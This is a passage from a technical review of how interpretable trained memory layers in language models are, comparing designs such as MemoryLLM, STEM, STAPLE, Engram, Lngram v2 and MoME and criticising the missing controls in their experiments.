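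They traced one such answer, the six-digit code 964876, in a model that had read a text of about 4,000 tokens four times. For each digit, they listed the eight slots that each of two memory layers read, along with the token that the model had last stored in each slot. About two thirds of the slots held the correct next digit. For the first digit, only 7 of the 16 did, and some of the others held digits from different codes. The model still gave the right answer, apparently because the correct slots all held the same digit while the wrong ones held a mix of tokens.

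This is the most direct record of a slot's content in any of these studies, but it includes only the latest write, and a slot can keep traces of earlier ones. At eight slots per token, 4,000 tokens produce about 32,000 writes to 262,144 slots, so few slots should hold more than one token. Zhao and Jones also tested texts of 128,000 tokens, which average about four writes per slot, so a single-token label would often be incomplete.

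A logged read doesn't always affect the output. A gate between 0 and 1 determines how much of the retrieved vector the layer uses. In models with unrestricted attention, the gate was usually close to zero, so the layer still read eight slots per token but used little of the retrieved vector. A log should therefore include the gate value as well as the slots.

The layer also retained stored content poorly. Zhao and Jones ran it on 4 million tokens from each of six fields, including law, medicine and mathematics, one after the other. Its predictions improved within each field, but the improvement often disappeared once it moved to the next. The text from each field caused over 100 writes per slot on average. Writing to only eight slots at a time doesn't protect earlier content if the layer can write to any slot. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by not updating the slots that other text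 depends on.

### The missing comparison

No study appears to score trained memory slots and ordinary neurons with the same interpretability measure. The nearest substitute is an experiment by EleutherAI, which built product keys into transcoders for the 135-million-parameter SmolLM 2. EleutherAI had Llama 3.1 70B describe 200 random features from each transcoder, then tested the descriptions with detection and fuzzing across the whole range of activations. Features from the product-key transcoders scored slightly higher than those from ordinary top-K transcoders.

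These features describe a finished dense model, so the result doesn't show how a language model uses memory slots it was trained with. The transcoders with product keys also needed more features to imitate the layer equally well, which makes the comparison less even. EleutherAI found that features that shared a half-key had more similar descriptions than other features. If the same is true of trained slots, many descriptions in a memory layer will be near-duplicates, and a test on randomly chosen texts won't reveal when a description fits a slot's neighbours just as well.

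The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. In a six-layer model, Lample and colleagues found that a memory with 16,384 slots gave the same perplexity as an ordinary feed-forward layer, 23.0, so these two models can be compared at about equal loss. A third model with 16,384 dense neurons in that layer would allow a comparison at equal width, which wouldn't be practical for a memory with a million slots. Korznikov and colleagues used the same two controls for the Sparse Transformer. Adding a PEER layer of the same size would help show whether any difference comes from the lookup or from storing fixed values.

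AutoInterp tests on random units from each model would need the usual controls, including untrained baselines and examples from the whole range of weights. The inactive texts for a slot should also include some for which the model reads other slots with the same half-key.

A second test would set one slot's value to zero and measure the change in loss on three sets of texts: those where the model reads the slot and the text fits the slot's description, those where it reads the slot but the text doesn't fit, and those where it doesn't read the slot. If the slot has one meaning and its description is right, the second set should be nearly empty. The third set would show how far the effects of the change spread through attention. Repeating the test with dense neurons that contribute about as much to the residual stream would show whether slots are more likely to have a single meaning, and whether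 changing them has more contained effects.

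## Memories addressed by the input token

In a product-key memory, a slot's address is a pair of numbers with no meaning of its own. Several designs from 2026 use the input token as the address instead. The model reads the slot for "Spain" whenever the text contains that token, and at no other time.

When the input token selects the memory slot, the slot's address is readable by construction, but its contents are not. An AutoInterp detection test would give every such slot a perfect score, because a description such as "active on the token *Spain*" predicts exactly when the model reads the slot. Slots filled with random numbers would get the same score, so evidence about the contents has to come from other tests.

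### MemoryLLM: feed-forward layers that see one token

The most radical of these designs is Apple's *MemoryLLM*. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) object to how Geva and colleagues annotated keys in an ordinary transformer. An ordinary feed-forward layer compares its keys with a vector that mixes the current token with everything earlier layers have added, and the mixture changes from layer to layer. Nobody can list the possible inputs, so researchers have to use examples to infer what a key responds to.

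This is a fair complaint about the method, though it doesn't show that ordinary keys have no meaning. MemoryLLM avoids the problem by changing the model. An ordinary block computes

$$\tilde{x}_l = x_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(x_l), \qquad x_{l+1} = \tilde{x}_l + FF_l(\tilde{x}_l)$$

whereas a MemoryLLM block computes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(x_l) + FF_l(\mathrm{LN}_l(x_0))$$

Here $x_0$ is the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token before the first block, and $\mathrm{LN}_l$ is layer $l$'s own normalisation. The feed-forward layer is an ordinary SwiGLU layer, but its input no longer depends on the rest of the text.

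The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each layer has only 128,256 possible inputs. After training, one can compute all the outputs once and store them in a table. For a model with about a billion parameters, 24 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 coordinates, the table takes up 12.6 GB and has 6.3 billion entries, about eight times the number of parameters the feed-forward layers had.

This layer is sparse when described as a table, since it reads one of 128,256 slots per token. But it is also a SwiGLU layer with 5,464 neurons, nearly all of which are active on every token. The readable address is a property of the table, and the neurons are no sparser than before.

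A slot for one token can also represent several things. The slot for "bank" has to serve texts about rivers and texts about money, and the slot for a fragment such as "un" has to serve every word that contains the fragment.

### What attention has to do instead

When MemoryLLM reads "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", each of its feed-forward layers adds the same vector at the question mark as it would if the question were about Chicago. The information that distinguishes Austin from Springfield has to reach that position through attention. Arora and colleagues found neurons in Llama that helped turn a state into its capital, but MemoryLLM's feed-forward layers can't contain neurons that respond to such a combination of city and question.

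More generally, the feed-forward layers' total direct contribution to the residual stream is

$$\sum_l FF_l(\mathrm{LN}_l(x_0))$$

which is one fixed vector per token. Leaving out the final normalisation, its direct effect on the next word is therefore a fixed list of scores, much like a table of which words tend to follow which. Anything that depends on context goes through attention, which can carry the slots' contents from earlier tokens to later ones. A complete printout of the table would leave that part of the model unexplained.

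Much of the table also seems to matter little. Jaiswal and colleagues removed one layer's table at a time and found that, on all eight tasks they tested, only removing those in the first few layers made a large difference. Compressing every layer's table to half its rank raised perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, only from 18.9 to 19.6.

### Clusters of tokens

Jaiswal and colleagues recorded how strongly every token in the vocabulary activates each key, then grouped tokens with similar activations. In the first layer, the groups included punctuation marks, personal names and places. A measure of how well the tokens cluster stayed high in all 24 layers. They conclude that tokens with similar meanings use similar keys, which might let researchers edit knowledge by changing particular keys.

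The paper does not compare its clusters with those from a dense model or an untrained layer, and an untrained layer could produce similar ones. Language models tend to give related words similar embeddings, and random keys preserve that similarity. If two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.9, their lists of match scores with 5,464 random keys will also have a similarity of about 0.9. Clustering the embeddings directly would show how much the trained keys add.

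Even if training did produce the clusters, they would group tokens, not keys. Two place names can have similar activations across thousands of keys without any one key representing places.

### Recall, reasoning and chance

In a second test, Jaiswal and colleagues multiplied the output of every feed-forward layer by a number α, which they lowered from 1 to 0.5. They report that performance fell more on recall tasks than on reasoning tasks. The table shows six of their eight tasks, with an added column for the score a model could get without understanding the questions.

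| Task | Their category | Score by guessing | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Recall | about 0 | 0.361 | 0.109 |
| ARC-Easy | Recall | 0.25 | 0.516 | 0.317 |
| HellaSwag | Reasoning | 0.25 | 0.372 | 0.330 |
| PIQA | Reasoning | 0.50 | 0.702 | 0.680 |
| WinoGrande | Reasoning | 0.50 | 0.523 | 0.501 |
| BoolQ | Reasoning | about 0.62 | 0.621 | 0.613 |

The pattern rests on very few tasks, because two of the four reasoning tasks are uninformative. On BoolQ the full model did no better than answering "yes" to every question, and on WinoGrande it was barely above chance, so neither score had much room to fall. On the other two, HellaSwag and PIQA, the model lost 35% and 11% of its lead over guessing, compared with 75% on ARC-Easy.

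LAMBADA is also an odd example of recall from training. It tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, using passages chosen because people need the wider context to guess that word. A table that receives one token at a time can't supply this context, so the large drop suggests that weakening the tables disrupts the rest of the model too.

### The price, and Flex-MemoryLLM

MemoryLLM predicts text less well than a dense model of the same size. After 50 billion training tokens, a MemoryLLM with 1.2 billion parameters had a perplexity of 20.9 on C4, while a dense model with 737 million reached 19.7. MemoryLLM compares better if we count only active parameters, which exclude those the table replaces. A MemoryLLM with 245 million active parameters had a perplexity of 22.1, while a dense model with 265 million had 23.2.

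Flex-MemoryLLM closes most of the gap by giving some of the feed-forward parameters access to context again. In the best version, 37.5% of each layer's feed-forward parameters form a module that takes the residual stream as input, and the rest form a token table as before. With 704 million active parameters out of 1.2 billion, it came close to a dense model of the same total size after training on 150 billion tokens.

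The repair weakens the case for readability because the new module's input is the same kind of mixture that Jaiswal and colleagues called uninterpretable. They also describe the module as linear. If it has no nonlinearity, it has no neurons with a privileged basis, so it may be harder to divide into units than the layer it replaces.

### STEM: one table inside a gated layer

Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, keep context in the layer but replace one of its three matrices with a table. A SwiGLU layer computes $(\mathrm{SiLU}(xG) \odot xU)V$. STEM replaces $xU$, known as the up-projection, with a vector $m_t$ that depends only on the current token t:

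$$FF(x) = (\mathrm{SiLU}(xG) \odot m_t)V$$

Neuron i now has the activation $\mathrm{SiLU}(x \cdot g_i)\,m_{t,i}$. Its gate still depends on the context, while the table gives it a fixed multiplier for each token, so one can sort the whole vocabulary by a neuron's multipliers without running the model. Since large SiLU values are positive, the sign of the multiplier also determines whether a strongly gated neuron adds or subtracts its value on that token.

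In models with about 350 million parameters, replacing the up-projection in a third of the layers raised the average score on eight tasks from 49.7 to 50.9, while replacing the gate lowered it to 49.1. The gate apparently needs the context to select what is relevant. *MoME* reports that STEM also predicted text better than dense models in three other comparisons, although the tables add many parameters.

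### Turning Spain into Germany

With STEM's tables, researchers can change what the model computes for a token without changing the text. In the main example, Sadhukhan and colleagues use the prompt "The capital of Spain is" and, at the position of "Spain", replace the vector for "Spain" with the one for "Germany" in every layer that has a table. If a neuron's gate is 2 and its multipliers for Spain and Germany are 1.5 and −0.5, its activation changes from 3 to −1.

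Everything else stays the same, including the input embedding for "Spain" and all the weights. The layers write their altered outputs to the residual stream, and attention carries the result to "is", where the model predicts the next word. The top prediction changes from "Madrid" to "Berlin", and the main alternatives also closely match those for a prompt about Germany.

Names often have different numbers of tokens. Sadhukhan and colleagues turn "United States of America" into "Czech Republic" by padding the shorter name or repeating its tokens, and the model then writes a paragraph about Prague. When the new name is longer, they use only its most informative tokens. A simpler method is to average the new name's vectors and use the average at every position, which they report works surprisingly well.

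This is much better evidence about what the vectors contain than the clusters are, because a random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce "Berlin". But the edit makes the model treat Spain as Germany rather than adding a new fact about Spain, so the model would probably also use Germany's vectors for Spain's language and currency. A more demanding test, like RAVEL, would change the capital and check that other facts about Spain stay the same.

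Sadhukhan and colleagues describe the edits as reliable, with few side effects, but the main text gives examples, not a success rate over many edits. They also found that the angles between different tokens' vectors are close to 90 degrees, and suggest that this reduces interference. Random vectors with thousands of coordinates are also nearly at right angles, so we can't infer from the angles alone what the vectors represent.

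### STAPLE: adding a table to a trained model

Sadhukhan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *STAPLE*, asked how to add such tables to a model that has already been trained. Replacing the up-projection discards useful weights, so STAPLE keeps it and adds the table's vector to its output:

$$FF(x) = (\mathrm{SiLU}(xG) \odot (xU + m_t))V$$

The vectors start at zero, so the converted model initially behaves exactly like the original. The researchers added tables to 12 of the 16 layers in OLMo-2 1B, an open model, and trained it for about 200 billion more tokens. STAPLE averaged 45.6 over ten tasks, compared with 44.4 for the dense model after the same amount of extra training and 39.9 for a STEM conversion.

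Keeping the up-projection seems to help only in conversion. In the earlier STEM experiments, with models trained from scratch, a version that kept the up-projection and added a table scored 50.6, slightly below the 50.9 for replacing the up-projection with a table.

The trained model relies heavily on its tables. Removing all 12 reduced the average score from 45.6 to 32.2. The score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell by 31 points to 9, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 7 points to 44. This is nearly the opposite of the MemoryLLM result, where recall seemed to suffer most. Neither experiment shows what kind of knowledge the tables hold, because the same damage to a model can lower scores more on some tasks than on others. A heavily damaged model can still pick the right multiple-choice answer, but one wrong step ruins a written calculation.

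### When the context overrides the slot

Sadhukhan and colleagues also tested whether context can override a slot. They asked the model for the maximum of five numbers but replaced the vectors for "maximum" with those for "minimum". Without examples in the prompt, the model gave the smallest number a probability of 0.93. After four examples with correct answers, it gave the largest number a probability of 0.97, with the swap still in place.

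A coding test gave a similar result. In a program that should find the largest entry in a list, the swap raised the probability of the wrong comparison sign, "<", from almost zero to 0.40. Adding four correct examples lowered the probability to 0.11. The gate may have reduced the slot's contribution, or the examples may have supplied stronger evidence through another pathway. Either way, the token and its vector alone were not enough to predict the answer.

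Replacing the vectors for one number changed every step of the model's answer to a word problem. The problem described a program with 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second, so the correct total is 60 + 180 + 126 = 366. When the researchers replaced the vectors for "60" with those for "120", the model calculated 120 + 360 + 252 = 732, the same answer it gave when they rewrote the question to use 120. But the replacement also applied to every "60" the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't separate how the model read the question from how it continued its answer. The researchers caution that this one example doesn't establish that edits are reliable in general.

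### Longer addresses

If the slot for "bank" has to serve several meanings, the address can include some context to separate them. Engram, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), looks up the last two or three tokens together, so "York" can have a different slot after "New" than after "Duke of".

A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token phrases, too many for each to have its own slot. Engram therefore uses a hash, a fixed formula that converts a phrase into a slot number, and unrelated phrases can share a slot. We can still calculate which slot a text will use, but the slot's contents may be a compromise between those phrases. A gate that depends on the hidden state controls how much of the retrieved vector the model uses.

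A short phrase may also leave out the context that matters. "At the bank" has the same address in a story about fishing as in one about a loan. Zheng, Wen and colleagues (2026) add in *Lngram v2* that addresses built from tokens depend on how the tokenizer splits the text and don't extend naturally to images.

Lngram v2 builds its addresses from hidden states. At each position it computes four numbers and records only whether each is positive. If the signs are positive, negative, positive and positive, the code is 1 + 4 + 8 = 13. The codes at the current position and the previous one or two positions determine the slot. If the previous code was 5, the pair (5, 13) selects one of 256 slots. Every combination of codes has its own slot, so there are no hash collisions. The layer does 128 of these lookups in parallel, each with its own four numbers.

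These addresses can reflect the whole preceding context, but a person can't read them directly. Researchers have to work out what a code means from the inputs that produce it, as they do with the keys of an ordinary layer.

Zheng and colleagues tried this on 10,000 captioned photographs, using a model that processes both images and text. They predicted which objects were present by finding examples with similar codes. After subtracting what image source and position could predict, the codes alone retained 66% to 84% of the predictive performance of the full hidden states. Individual codes were much less informative. One was associated with giraffes, but giraffes were present in only 22% of the cases where it occurred, compared with an expected 2%. Using all 128 codes worked 2 to 12 times as well as using the best single code.

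A random version of the codes would be a useful control, because random signs also preserve similarity. Two hidden states 30 degrees apart would share about 62 of 128 random codes on average, compared with 8 for two states at right angles. Some of the retained information may therefore come from the hidden states rather than from how Lngram v2 learned to divide them.

### Several slots per token

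*MoME* combines the two approaches. Each token has its own row, as in STEM, but the row contains several slots, and a small router uses the hidden state to choose among them. In the basic version, unlike slots in a product-key memory, the slots for "bank" can't also serve unrelated words. The address is therefore partly readable, because we know the word in advance but not which of its slots the model will use. The retrieved vector goes into an attention layer, not a feed-forward layer.

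To test whether the slots correspond to meanings, the researchers took 670 pairs of sentences that share a word, used in the same sense in some pairs and in different senses in others. Their model had 12 memory layers with 12 heads each, and each of the 144 heads chose two of 12 slots. In 117 heads, the weights on the slots differed more between different senses than between uses of the same sense. The same was true of the choice of slots in 110 heads.

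If routing didn't depend on meaning, about 72 of the 144 places would show each pattern by chance. The observed counts are well above that, although the places aren't independent, since they belong to one model and were tested on the same sentences. The counts also reflect only the direction of the difference, so a place is counted as positive even if the two senses of a word use almost the same slots. And sentences that use a word in the same sense tend to be about similar topics, so the router could be responding to the topic.

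It's also unclear how much the choice of slots helps the model. In one comparison, MoME had a loss of 0.6990 bits per byte. A version that combined the slots in the same way for every occurrence of a token had a loss of 0.7044, no better than a dense model without memory (0.7042). But in a longer run, a simpler memory with fixed vectors for each token did slightly better than MoME on unseen text from the training collection and slightly worse on three other collections.

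The paper acknowledges that it lacks causal tests. One such test could follow STEM's swaps. Given a sentence about a river, the model would be made to use the slots that "bank" normally uses in sentences about money, to see whether it continues with words about loans and deposits.
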